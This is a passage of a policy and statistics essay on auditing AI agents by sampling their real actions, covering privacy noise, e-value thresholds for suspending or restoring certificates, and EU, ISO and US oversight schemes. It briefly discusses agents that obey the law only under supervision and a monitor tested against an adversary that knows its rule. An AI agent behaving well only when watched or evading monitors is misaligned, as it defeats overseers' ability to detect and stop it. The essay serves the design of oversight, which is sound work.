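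*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Google system that protects privacy mathematically. A language model extracts keywords from each conversation, and the system adds random noise when it counts them in each group (*SHIP*, 2026). The system can then write the summary from keywords that many conversations share. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image requests, argues that private details in the keywords therefore won't reach the summaries, even if a model fails to remove them. The study also reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without this protection.

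A summary describes what is common, so it would probably leave out a scheme of 40 fraudulent payments in a month. The auditor also can't judge whether an action was lawful from a description of its group. But a summary can show her what kind of work the unread actions involve, which helps her decide whether they could plausibly be unlawful ten times as often as the rest. It can also show that users have started to give the agent new tasks.

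### Differential privacy and its cost in reviews

Urania's guarantee is called differential privacy. It limits how much any published result can depend on one record. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries of this kind, gives the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

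Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or changing one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns little about whether a particular person's record is in the logs. A smaller ε gives more protection.

The auditor could achieve this by adding a random whole number to the count of violations before anyone outside sees it. For ε = 1, the number would be zero 46% of the time, plus or minus one 34% of the time, and further from zero otherwise. An auditor who looks at the evidence once would then need about 4,700 reviews instead of 3,960 to stay within the error limits, which would take 78 days instead of 66. With ε = 0.1, she would need about 22,500 reviews, which would take more than a year.

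She can also turn each noisy count into an e-value by dividing its probability at the intolerable rate by its probability at the tolerable rate, with the noise included in both. The table shows roughly how many reviews she needs to reach an e-value of 100 when the agent is at the intolerable rate and ε is 1, ignoring overshoot.

| Counts released | Reviews needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 1,800 | 30 |
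| Monthly, with noise | 3,050 | 51 |
| Weekly, with noise | 5,550 | 92 |
| Daily, with noise | 20,200 | 337 |

Releasing counts daily reduces accuracy because each count needs its own noise, and a day's 60 reviews contain only 0.24 violations on average, even at the intolerable rate.

An auditor who publishes only the decision to stop can do better than this. *DP-SPRT* (2025), a private version of Wald's test, discusses earlier mechanisms that report only whether a result has crossed a threshold. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) also adapts Wald's test, under a variant called Rényi differential privacy, and analyses its errors and expected number of reviews. Any such method has to hide the effect of a single record, but a test for rare violations depends heavily on single records, as in the running example, where six violations decide the case.

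The noise protects people from those who see the published result, but not from the reviewer, who has read the original records. A notice that an agent's certificate was suspended on day 20 reveals almost nothing about any user, so adding noise to it hardly justifies months of delay. Noise makes more sense if the authority publishes detailed counts, such as the number of violations at each clinic that uses the agent.

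### Whether sampling itself protects privacy

The auditor draws 1,800 of 2,000,000 actions a month, or 0.09%. In the copyright case, Wang counted the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million as one of the safeguards, and the argument is stronger for a sample of 1,800. If a user's agent performs 40 actions in a month, there is a 3.5% chance that the auditor draws any of them.

Over a year, however, that chance rises to 35%. The reviewer also reads the task surrounding each sampled action. If tasks average 40 actions, 1,800 draws could expose at least 72,000 actions a month to her, or 3.6% of the total. Showing her only the parts she needs would reduce this.

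Random sampling reduces the number of people whose records the auditor reads, but it does not protect the people in the sample. Reading a random 0.09% of the records in full satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0009, because one person's record makes no difference unless the auditor draws it. However, statisticians usually want δ to be far below 1 divided by the number of records, here 1 in 2,000,000, to exclude procedures like this one, which expose a few people completely. Secrecy rules and pseudonyms therefore have to protect the people in the sample.

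### When a reviewer finds a user's crime

A reviewer may discover that a user has committed or is planning a crime. The agent's own action may still be lawful. If the agent hired a van for a user whose messages mention a burglary, the reviewer has to judge the van hire separately from the burglary, and the information the agent had may affect that judgment.

In many countries, people who learn of a past crime have no general duty to report it, but some laws require reporting in specific cases. Germany punishes anyone who knows of certain planned crimes, such as murder or robbery, and doesn't report them in time to prevent them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The last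 two duties fall on companies, but an auditor may trigger them by telling the operator what she found.

An authority could go further and require reviewers to report every crime. This would punish a few users because a random draw picked them, and others would refuse consent or move to contracts without data retention. If this raised the unreviewable share from 2% to 3%, the worst-case violation rate would rise from 2.1% to 3.1%. In the United States, courts might also treat a compulsory audit that passes evidence to the police as a government search, which normally requires a warrant. In the EU, Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, so the audit law would have to authorise even the reviewer's notes.

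A narrower rule would require the reviewer to report a user only when the law demands it or someone's life or safety is at risk. Otherwise she would record her verdict on the agent's action under a pseudonym and keep the rest confidential. Some frauds she knows about would then go unreported, which victims would find hard to accept. The authority should publish the rule before the first draw so that users know what a review can lead to and reviewers don't have to decide case by case whether to break confidentiality.

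## Rules for suspending, restoring and withdrawing a certificate

Before the first draw, the authority should publish the rule it will use to decide, from the reviews and e-values, whether to suspend, restore or withdraw the certificate. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the record can pick the outcome. The running example could use the following rule.

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Renew | The evidence against an intolerable rate reaches 20 |
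| Continue with more reviews | Neither body of evidence has reached its threshold, until day 66 at the latest |
| Suspend | The evidence against a tolerable rate reaches 100, or a panel confirms a grave violation |
| Withdraw | The operator altered or withheld records, or has not earned restoration within six months of a suspension |

A permanent monitor such as CUSUM would need a higher threshold than 100.

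Other proposals list events instead of numbers as grounds for suspending or revoking a certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes a scheme of machine-readable certificates for high-risk AI. An authority can suspend or revoke one after a material incident, when evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, when the system changes beyond its approved scope, or when regulators update their thresholds. These events call for different responses, because new tests can show whether a changed system is still lawful but can't repair a log that the operator has falsified. The example therefore reserves withdrawal for falsified logs and failed restorations.

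### Who bears the burden of proof

Some records will still meet neither condition on day 66, so the rule must specify what happens to them. This choice matters more with a shorter deadline. The table shows the results of a single look after one month (1,800 reviews), with thresholds of two violations for renewal and seven for suspension.

| True violation rate | Renewal justified | Inconclusive | Suspension justified |
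|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 500 | 30% | 62% | 7% |
| 1 in 250 | 3% | 39% | 58% |

If the certificate stays in force after an inconclusive record, 39% of agents at the intolerable rate keep it as a result. If it ends, 27% of agents at the tolerable rate lose it as a result. For agents at a rate of 1 in 500, most outcomes depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

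The argument for placing the burden of proof on the auditor is that suspension is a penalty. People have built their work around the agent, and whoever takes it away should have to show why. Without that burden, an authority could also end certificates by reviewing very little. But if the auditor bears the burden, the operator gains from a weak audit, and so has a reason to deliver documents late or classify more actions as privileged.

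The argument for placing the burden of an inconclusive record on the operator is that the operator can do something about it. It can pay for more reviews, or it can build an agent whose rate of illegal actions is well below the limit, since an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 almost never gets an inconclusive result. The drawback is that the number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many actions the agent takes, so a small firm would have to pay for about as many as a large one.

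Medicine regulators already place the burden of proof on the developer. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) model a developer who runs successive trials. The regulator multiplies the resulting e-values and approves the product once the result reaches a preset threshold. If this doesn't happen within a fixed number of steps, the product stays off the market. The regulator refunds part of the trial costs after approval so that they don't deter developers. In simulations with data on antibiotics, this scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard fixed-length trials. A similar refund for reviews could help small operators, though the result comes from a model of drug approval.

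US groundwater regulation reverses the burden of proof when a site enters corrective action. In guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the hypothesis during routine monitoring is that the water meets the standard, so the data have to show contamination. During corrective action, the hypothesis is that the water exceeds the standard. *Project Life Cycle Stages*, from ITRC, a network of US state regulators, explains that the site is then considered contaminated and should leave corrective action only when there is enough evidence that it has been cleaned up.

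A certificate could follow the same pattern, with the burden of proof on the auditor while the certificate runs and on the operator at the end of the term and after a suspension. This would be fair only if the operator had the right to buy extra reviews before the term ends.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The 1% limit on false alarms, and with it the threshold of 100, was only an assumption. An authority could derive the threshold from what the two errors cost. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs the operator and its users $600,000. Leaving an agent at the intolerable rate in service for another month means 6,000 unlawful actions more than the certificate tolerates. At $200 of damage each, that is $1.2 million. Suppose also that 1 in 200 certified agents is at the intolerable rate, so the odds are 199 to 1 that a given agent is tolerable. Suspension is then cheaper on average if

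e-value > 199 × ($600,000 / $1,200,000) ≈ 100

At this point the agent has about a one in three chance of being at the intolerable rate, so either choice costs $400,000 on average.

The threshold changes in proportion to the costs, falling as the damage from an unlawful action rises. If an unlawful action does $20 of damage, the threshold is about 1,000. At $2,000 it is about 10, and up to 10% of tolerable agents would eventually lose their certificates. The formula compares one month of service with one month of suspension, but an auditor who can look again tomorrow should wait for somewhat stronger evidence, because one more day allows at most 200 excess violations.

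The formula also gives a reason to reverse the burden of proof after a suspension. Before any reviews, the odds of 199 to 1 favour leaving the agent in service. If half of all repaired agents are still as bad as before, the odds are even, and the formula favours keeping the agent out until new evidence arrives because restoring a bad agent does more harm than keeping out a good one.

### Harm during detection

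With a threshold of 100, catching an agent at the intolerable rate takes 33 days on average. The table compares ways of reducing the harm the agent does in the meantime.

| Response | Days to suspension | Unlawful actions above the tolerated number | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 reviews a day, threshold 100 | 33 | 6,700 | none |
| 120 reviews a day | 17 | 3,300 | 1,800 more reviews every month |
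| Threshold lowered to 20 | 23 | 4,600 | risk of wrongful suspension up to 5% instead of 1% |
| 180 reviews a day once the evidence reaches 10 | 23 | 4,700 | extra reviews for at most 10% of tolerable agents |
| A tenth of the usual volume once the evidence reaches 20 | 33 | 4,800 | wrongful restriction of at most 5% of tolerable agents |

Extra reviews triggered by moderate evidence prevent about as much harm as a lower threshold, without causing more wrongful suspensions. They don't bias the test, because the auditor sets each day's number of draws before seeing that day's results. A cap on volume works because the evidence grows with the number of reviews, and 60 reviews give the auditor as much evidence about 6,667 actions a day as about 66,667. With both measures together, the excess falls to about 4,000.

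Most of the remaining harm happens before there is even moderate evidence, and only more routine reviews would reduce it.

An authority can also restrict one kind of action. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes a control system for agents that manage computer infrastructure, in which a suspension can cover a single class of actions, a domain or an execution path. If half of the agent's violations are unlawful refunds, blocking refunds stops half of the violations at once. But the rest of the agent's work then has a violation rate of about 1 in 500. At that rate the evidence for suspension no longer grows, because the auditor is betting on a rate of 1 in 250, and the agent could keep committing about twice the tolerated number of violations. The restriction therefore needs an end date, after which the operator has to show that the remaining work is tolerable.

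### Choosing the level of proof after seeing the evidence

Suppose that restricting a tolerable agent costs $120,000, suspending it costs $600,000 and withdrawing its certificate costs $3 million. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives a rule for choosing among these steps. The authority first sets a bound on the average cost of acting against a tolerable agent, here $6,000. It then takes the strongest step whose cost is at most the e-value times the bound. An e-value of 30 allows steps that cost up to $180,000, so the authority restricts the agent. An e-value of 132 allows suspension, and one of 500 or more allows withdrawal.

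The cost of the step is never more than the e-value times $6,000, and the e-value of a tolerable agent is at most 1 on average, so the average cost is at most $6,000. This holds no matter when the authority chose the list of steps or estimated their costs. If a rival agent comes onto the market and a suspension would now cost users only $300,000, an e-value of 60 is enough to suspend, even though the authority learned of the rival after seeing the evidence.

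P-values don't allow this. In Grünwald's example with the same proportions, the authority takes the strongest step whose loss times the p-value is within the bound, and the average loss comes to 2.6 times the bound. The average loss can grow without limit as the number of steps increases. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) shows that if a researcher picks the significance level after seeing the p-value, the true error rate can exceed the chosen level by an unlimited factor on average. With e-values, the average ratio of the true error rate to the chosen level is at most 1.

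The guarantee applies to averages over all audits and doesn't give the probability that a particular suspension is wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that a guarantee that holds separately for each level chosen afterwards is generally unattainable.

The authority must also fix the bound before it sees the evidence. Grünwald suggests setting it to the cost of doing nothing when action was needed. In the example that is $1.2 million, which would justify a $600,000 suspension at an e-value of 0.5, before the auditor had found anything. His suggestion leaves out how rare bad agents are. Dividing $1.2 million by the odds of 199 to 1 against an agent being bad gives about $6,000, the bound used above.

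The guarantee can also fail if the auditor acts evening by evening, restricting the agent when the evidence first reaches 20 and suspending it when it first reaches 100. Her harshest step then depends on the highest value the evidence ever reached. This peak behaves like a p-value, so the average loss can again reach 2.6 times the bound. Multiplying all three thresholds by 2.6, to 52, 260 and 1,300, restores the guarantee. The limits on each separate error, such as 1% for a wrongful suspension at 100, hold with or without this change.

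### Suspension for one grave violation

Some violations, such as emptying a pensioner's account or breaking into a hospital's server, are so serious that an authority won't wait to estimate the agent's violation rate before suspending its certificate. The case for suspending it immediately is that the harm can't be undone and that one violation may reveal a fault that will recur whenever the same situation does. Investigators can find such a fault by examining the event, but not by counting violations.

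The objection is that this rule punishes rare bad luck. Suppose two agents each take 2,000,000 actions a month and commit one grave violation a month. The auditor samples 0.09% of the actions, so for each agent it finds a grave violation in about 1% of years. One agent may therefore lose its certificate while the other, which behaves no better, keeps it.

The objection is weak for violations found in the sample. If the authority sets a separate limit of one grave violation per 2,000,000 actions, an agent at that limit has only about a 1% chance a year of having a grave violation found in its sample. Suspending at the first one is therefore a rate test with that yearly false-alarm risk. An agent that commits 100 grave violations a month would have about a two-in-three chance of being caught within a year.

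The objection has more force when a victim or a newspaper reveals the violation. An agent that performs 2,000,000 actions a month is about 100 times as likely to have such an incident as one that performs 20,000 with the same grave-violation rate. A rule that suspends after any incident therefore suspends high-volume agents, and agents whose victims complain, more often than others. Such a suspension makes more sense as a short precaution than as a finding about the rate. It could cover only the type of action involved and lapse after 14 days unless investigators find that the cause remains.

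The authority should list the grave offences beforehand and have a panel confirm any finding that one occurred, since most findings by a single imperfect reviewer can be false. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act for users on online platforms, recommends notice, a chance to cure the problem, appeal and recertification where the risk is disputed or the operator can remedy it. In a grave case, these steps would have to come after the suspension, because waiting for them would defeat its purpose.

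### Many certified agents at once

An authority that monitors 200 agents with a 1% limit on false alarms for each should expect up to two wrongful suspensions on average. If one agent is at the intolerable rate, the authority may end up with three suspensions, two of them wrong.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, limit the average share of wrong decisions among all those taken, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. To keep it within 10%, the authority sorts the agents by e-value and finds the largest number k for which the top k agents all have an e-value of at least

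200 / (0.10 × k)

The authority suspends the k agents with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k agents have e-values of at least 2,000/k. Suspending one agent requires an e-value of 2,000, suspending two requires 1,000 each, and suspending ten requires 200 each. Suppose the highest e-values are 2,600, 1,400, 700, 450 and 130. The authority suspends three agents, because the top three are above the required 667, but the fourth is below the 500 required for four suspensions and the fifth is below the 400 required for five. A threshold of 100 would have suspended all five.

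The limit holds however the agents' records depend on one another, whereas the usual p-value version of the method needs a correction to guarantee this. This is useful because many certified agents run on the same underlying model, so one update can affect them all.

Under this method, a lone bad agent loses its certificate only when its e-value reaches 2,000 instead of 100, which takes about 20 more days and allows some 3,900 more excess violations. An operator's certificate also depends on other operators' agents. If another agent's e-value rose to 600, the agent with 450 would lose its certificate although nothing in its own record had changed. When many agents are bad, the threshold can even fall below 100, and the authority should rule that out if it has promised each operator a 1% limit.

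Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, point out that a decision of this kind can stop holding as more data arrive, because the evidence against an agent may fall again. Using each agent's highest past e-value would prevent this, but they show by a counterexample that it can break the guarantee. They therefore shrink the highest value first, for instance to its square root minus 1, so that a peak of about 10,200 counts as 100. In their simulation with 200 hypotheses, this reduced power appreciably. A suspension rule mostly avoids the problem because agents suspended together all stop acting, so the evidence against each of them stays the same.

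Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no detector with a finite average time to a false alarm can limit the false discovery rate at every possible stopping time. Under permanent monitoring, an alarm eventually comes even if no agent ever gets worse, and every suspension up to then is wrong. The paper proposes a limit that grows in proportion to the expected monitoring time. With 200 agents and an expected monitoring time of one year, or 21,900 reviews per agent, a 10% limit would require a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic of about 44 million to suspend one agent alone. Detecting a rise to 1 in 250 would then take about 4,500 reviews, compared with 3,000 at a threshold of one million.

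### Permanent revocation

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies a monitor that permanently ends an agent's authority at the first alarm. The monitor divides its stake among many violation rates above a reference rate, as in a mixture, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a preset threshold. Singh proves that the number of violations in excess of the reference rate grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubles the allowance. This holds for any behaviour, even if an adversary can see the monitor's current reading.

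A monitor that bets on a single rate has no such bound, so if it bets on 1 in 250, an agent whose true rate is 1 in 500 can go undetected for years.

Singh tested the monitor on simulated banking tasks, in 48 runs of 24 tasks each, against an adversary who knew its rule. Runs averaged 12.00 violations without monitoring, 3.81 with the mixture and 4.71 with a single-rate monitor. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without interference. Most of the reduction came from doing fewer tasks, since revocation cut the average number from 24.00 to 12.21. Half of the tasks had a violation without monitoring, and at that rate 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations.

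The result would transfer poorly to rare violations, because Singh's bound contains a term that grows as the reference rate shrinks. With a reference rate of 1 in 1,000 and 21,900 reviews in a year, the bound allows about 1,700 more sampled violations than expected at the reference rate, but an agent at the intolerable rate of 1 in 250 would produce only about 66 more. His monitor also spreads its bets evenly over rates up to 100%, so very little of the stake is near 1 in 250. An auditor would have to put most of the stake on low rates.

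The proof requires trustworthy records of every outcome and does not cover anything that happens before the alarm. It also does not protect against an agent that was much better than the reference rate and gets worse. If an agent's rate of unlawful actions rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it commits 1,800 more of them a month without exceeding the reference. The bound also assumes that revocation is final, so each restoration would give the agent a new allowance.

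### Evidence for restoring a certificate

Most suspensions should be reversible, if only because some will be wrong. The operator would have to show that the agent's rate is no longer intolerable, using only actions that the repaired version has performed. This is a practical problem because a suspended agent performs no actions.

One solution is to let the agent work under supervision at 1% of its usual volume, or 667 actions a day. The agent proposes each action, and an employee approves or rejects it. The auditor samples 60 proposals a day, including those the employee rejects, and judges them as if the agent had carried them out. Otherwise the audit would measure the employee's vigilance. If no sampled proposal is unlawful, the test reaches its threshold of 20 after 997 reviews, or 17 days, the same as at full volume. An agent at the intolerable rate would propose fewer than three unlawful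 actions a day. The authority should pick the users for the trial at random, because an operator would choose easy ones.

An agent that obeys the law only under supervision would pass this trial. The auditor can allow for that by reviewing more actions in the first weeks after the agent returns to full volume.

A repaired agent may need to meet a higher standard than one that never failed. If half of all repairs don't work, about 1 in 21 agents restored at an e-value threshold of 20 will still be at the intolerable rate. Lowering that share to 1% takes an e-value of about 100, or roughly 1,530 clean reviews in 26 days.

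The new evidence is valid only while the agent stays the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists changes that usually invalidate a test record. They include a wider scope of operation, actions with more serious consequences, new access, the removal of a critical control, new ways of delegating work between agents, and any change to the model or the software around it that could alter the tested behaviour. An operator that makes such a change during the trial would have to start again.

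### Repeated attempts at recertification

Starting again can let an agent return to service without having improved. Each attempt gives an agent at the intolerable rate up to a 5% chance of passing, so its chance of passing at least once can reach about 23% after five attempts and over half after 14. An operator could improve the agent's chances by abandoning every attempt at the first violation. The agent would then need only 997 clean reviews in a row, which at the intolerable rate would take about 13,300 reviews on average, or some seven months.

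The auditor can combine the e-values from repeated attempts with the same version by multiplying or averaging them, since each attempt uses fresh random draws. Suppose three attempts produce e-values of 0.2, 3 and 30 against an intolerable rate. The third alone would pass the threshold of 20, but the product is only 18 and the average is about 11.

If the operator submits a new version each time, the auditor can't combine the evidence across attempts, but she can raise the threshold to 20 × k × (k + 1) for the k-th attempt. If every version is intolerable, the chance that any of them ever passes is then at most 5%. Passing takes 1,227 clean reviews on the first attempt, 1,592 on the second and about 2,560, or 43 days, on the tenth.

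Raising the requirement faster can prevent false certifications, but it can also reduce the number of certificates issued. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates 24 rounds of re-entry for a system under use-based AI rules. In the harder scenario, with systems close to the limit, giving each round the same error allowance led to at least one false certification in 23% of runs. Halving the allowance each round reduced this to about 1%, but cut the average number of certificates from 16 to 3.6. An authority that cares about the share of false certificates might accept the constant allowance, since only about 1.6% of the certificates issued under it were false, but an authority that cares about any single dangerous agent would not.

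The standard should also stay fixed from one version to the next. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies regulators that repeatedly test and approve modified medical software. In simulations, policies without error guarantees regularly let accuracy decline step by step, which drug researchers call bio-creep. If the authority let each new version of an agent have a 20% higher rate of illegal actions than the last, eight versions would raise the rate from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 250.

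## Who audits agents and who may suspend a certificate

The suspension rules assume that an auditor is allowed to sample an agent's real actions and that an authority can act on the result. As of October 2026, the main arrangements for checking AI systems after release work differently. The table compares four of them with the audit in the running example. A notified body is a testing organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products, and AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents.

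| Arrangement | Object of the check | Records | Frequency | Who checks | Who can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | whether a high-risk system still meets the Act's requirements | performance data from users and other sources | over the system's lifetime, no interval | the provider itself | no certificate, but public authorities can restrict the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | quality management and technical documentation | documents, training and test data, extra tests | "periodic" | notified body | notified body |
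| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | a company's management system | documents, interviews, selected records | at least once a calendar year | certification body | certification body |
| AIUC-1 | behaviour in adversarial test scenarios | test results | quarterly | the standard's owner, with an outside audit firm | no rule in its first auditor's press release |
| Running example | lawfulness of real actions | random sample from a sealed list | 60 actions a day | independent auditor | authority |

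Only the running example has a numerical limit on unlawful actions and a rule for when there is enough evidence. The AI Act and the ISO standard leave both to judgement, and the February 2026 press release from AIUC-1's first authorised auditor mentions neither.

### The provider's own monitoring in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The effort must be proportionate to the risks, but the article sets no sample size and no level at which the provider has to act. Reviewing complaints and error reports every quarter might satisfy it, and so might drawing 60 random actions a day. The Commission has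 until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the monitoring plan, which would be a natural place for a sampling rule.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changed the Act's dates. The rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 72's monitoring duty, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert says applies from 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products. But a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet, so the duty has little content before December 2027.

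Agents on the market before those dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A developer that updates an agent every few weeks will probably make a significant change before long, but has a reason to call each update minor.

### When a notified body can suspend a certificate

Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body before they go on sale. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data and run its own tests, but gets access to the model only after other means have failed. The provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. The body later audits whether the provider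 still applies its quality management system. For these audits, the provider must give it "all necessary information", which might include logs of real actions, although the annex doesn't mention them.

*Article 44* of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must take proportionality into account and give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Without such a finding, a certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the provider can have it extended after a reassessment.

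A notified body couldn't suspend a certificate just because an e-value had reached 100. Its finding has to concern the Act's requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and accuracy, and these don't include a tolerable rate of unlawful actions. A high rate could be evidence that the provider's risk management has failed, but the body would still have to consider whether the provider could correct the problem in time. If it allowed 30 days, an agent at the intolerable rate could commit another 6,000 unlawful actions above the tolerated number.

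Most agents will never hold such a certificate. According to VDE, a German technology association, providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones generally carry out the assessment themselves. A hiring agent therefore has no certificate to suspend. The Omnibus adds a category that includes "Agentic AI" to the list of technologies for which a testing organisation can seek designation, so notified bodies may still acquire the expertise to assess agents.

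National authorities supervise the notified bodies. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, a notified body has to report every suspension and withdrawal to the authority that designated it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* gives a body that loses its own designation 10 days to tell its clients, and gives the authority three months to report on the consequences for the certificates.

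### The AI Office's power to appoint auditors

The Omnibus makes the European Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, such as border-management systems. This covers many of the agents that AI laboratories sell. The Office can order a company to give access to a system and to retain data. It can also inspect premises and appoint independent outside auditors, all without first opening a formal investigation. A company that refuses an inspection or breaks a binding commitment risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Office can also restrict a system or take it off the market.

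The Office could use these powers to run a sampling audit, but nothing obliges it to check any system regularly. When a national authority reports a suspected breach, the Office has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers. In that time, an agent at the intolerable rate would commit 24,000 more unlawful actions than the tolerated number.

The Office can also close a case by making a company's promises binding. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the information it gave was misleading. A promise to submit to daily sampling would suit this procedure, because the Office could use the results to check whether the company's other promises were working.

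### ISO/IEC 17021-1 and AIUC-1

A company can also get its management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The bodies that issue these certificates follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), which covers management systems of all kinds and prescribes a three-year cycle with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year. The certification body has to suspend the certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or doesn't allow audits at the required frequency. It restores the certificate once the client has resolved the problem, and withdraws it or narrows its scope if the client misses the deadline. According to a note in the standard, most suspensions are expected to last no more than six months, the same limit as in the running example.

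Obstructing audits would be a useful ground for suspension in a sampling audit too. But the certificate concerns the company's procedures, so a company could have a documented process for handling unlawful actions, follow it faithfully and still run an agent that acts unlawfully at the intolerable rate.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, and the audit firm Schellman, its first authorised auditor, collects the audit evidence. According to Schellman's announcement (2026), certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, and AIUC repeats its behavioural tests every quarter.

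There would be enough scenarios to support a statistical claim about them, since 2,995 clean results in a random sample would rule out even a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the claim would apply only to the scenarios. They are deliberately hostile, so the agent may do better in ordinary work, but it may do worse in situations they don't cover. An update released just after a test could also run for almost three months before the next one. At the intolerable rate, the agent could take up to 18,000 more unlawful actions than the tolerated number in that time.

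AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. An insurer loses money when a certified agent causes a claim, so it has a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks. This reason is weaker for violations that rarely lead to claims, such as sending marketing messages to people who have opted out.

### US state laws and voluntary commitments

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028. An annual audit could be very precise if the auditor sampled from the whole year's actions, but by then an agent that had been breaking the law at the intolerable rate since January would have committed 72,000 more unlawful actions than the tolerated number.

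Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help an authority keep out auditors who had misreported samples, but it wouldn't determine what an auditor may read.

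At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable. An auditor who found an intolerable violation rate could report it to the company's board, but the accord wouldn't force the company to stop the agent.

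Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Such evaluators could be well placed to review sampled actions, because the logs would not have to leave the company. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or end the arrangement, and it remains the only party that can stop its agent.

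### Four levels of assurance

Other proposals would give auditors more access than any of these arrangements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What can still escape her | Rough cost |
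|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | the model through its interface, a few internal documents | any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | months | samples of training and test logs, internal records, staff interviews | problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | several years | all systems and decisions, with continuous automated monitoring | deception through compromised monitoring or collusion | several million dollars a year |
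| 4, very high | continuous | all of this plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible now, but think they might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment begins soon. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out or certify such audits, including AIUC, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

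A sampling audit doesn't fit neatly into these levels because they describe audits of a whole company, and it checks only one agent. Like a level 4 audit, it needs tamper-evident logs and continuous checks, but it covers only one narrow question and costs less. If a legal review costs $50, the 21,900 reviews in a year would cost about $1.1 million, roughly as much as a level 2 audit. The gateway that records the actions would cost extra.

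Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among the ways to catch selective disclosure at the highest levels. Auditors could also use it at lower levels. At level 2 they have to assume that the areas they sample represent the rest, but an auditor who draws at random from a complete list can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole.

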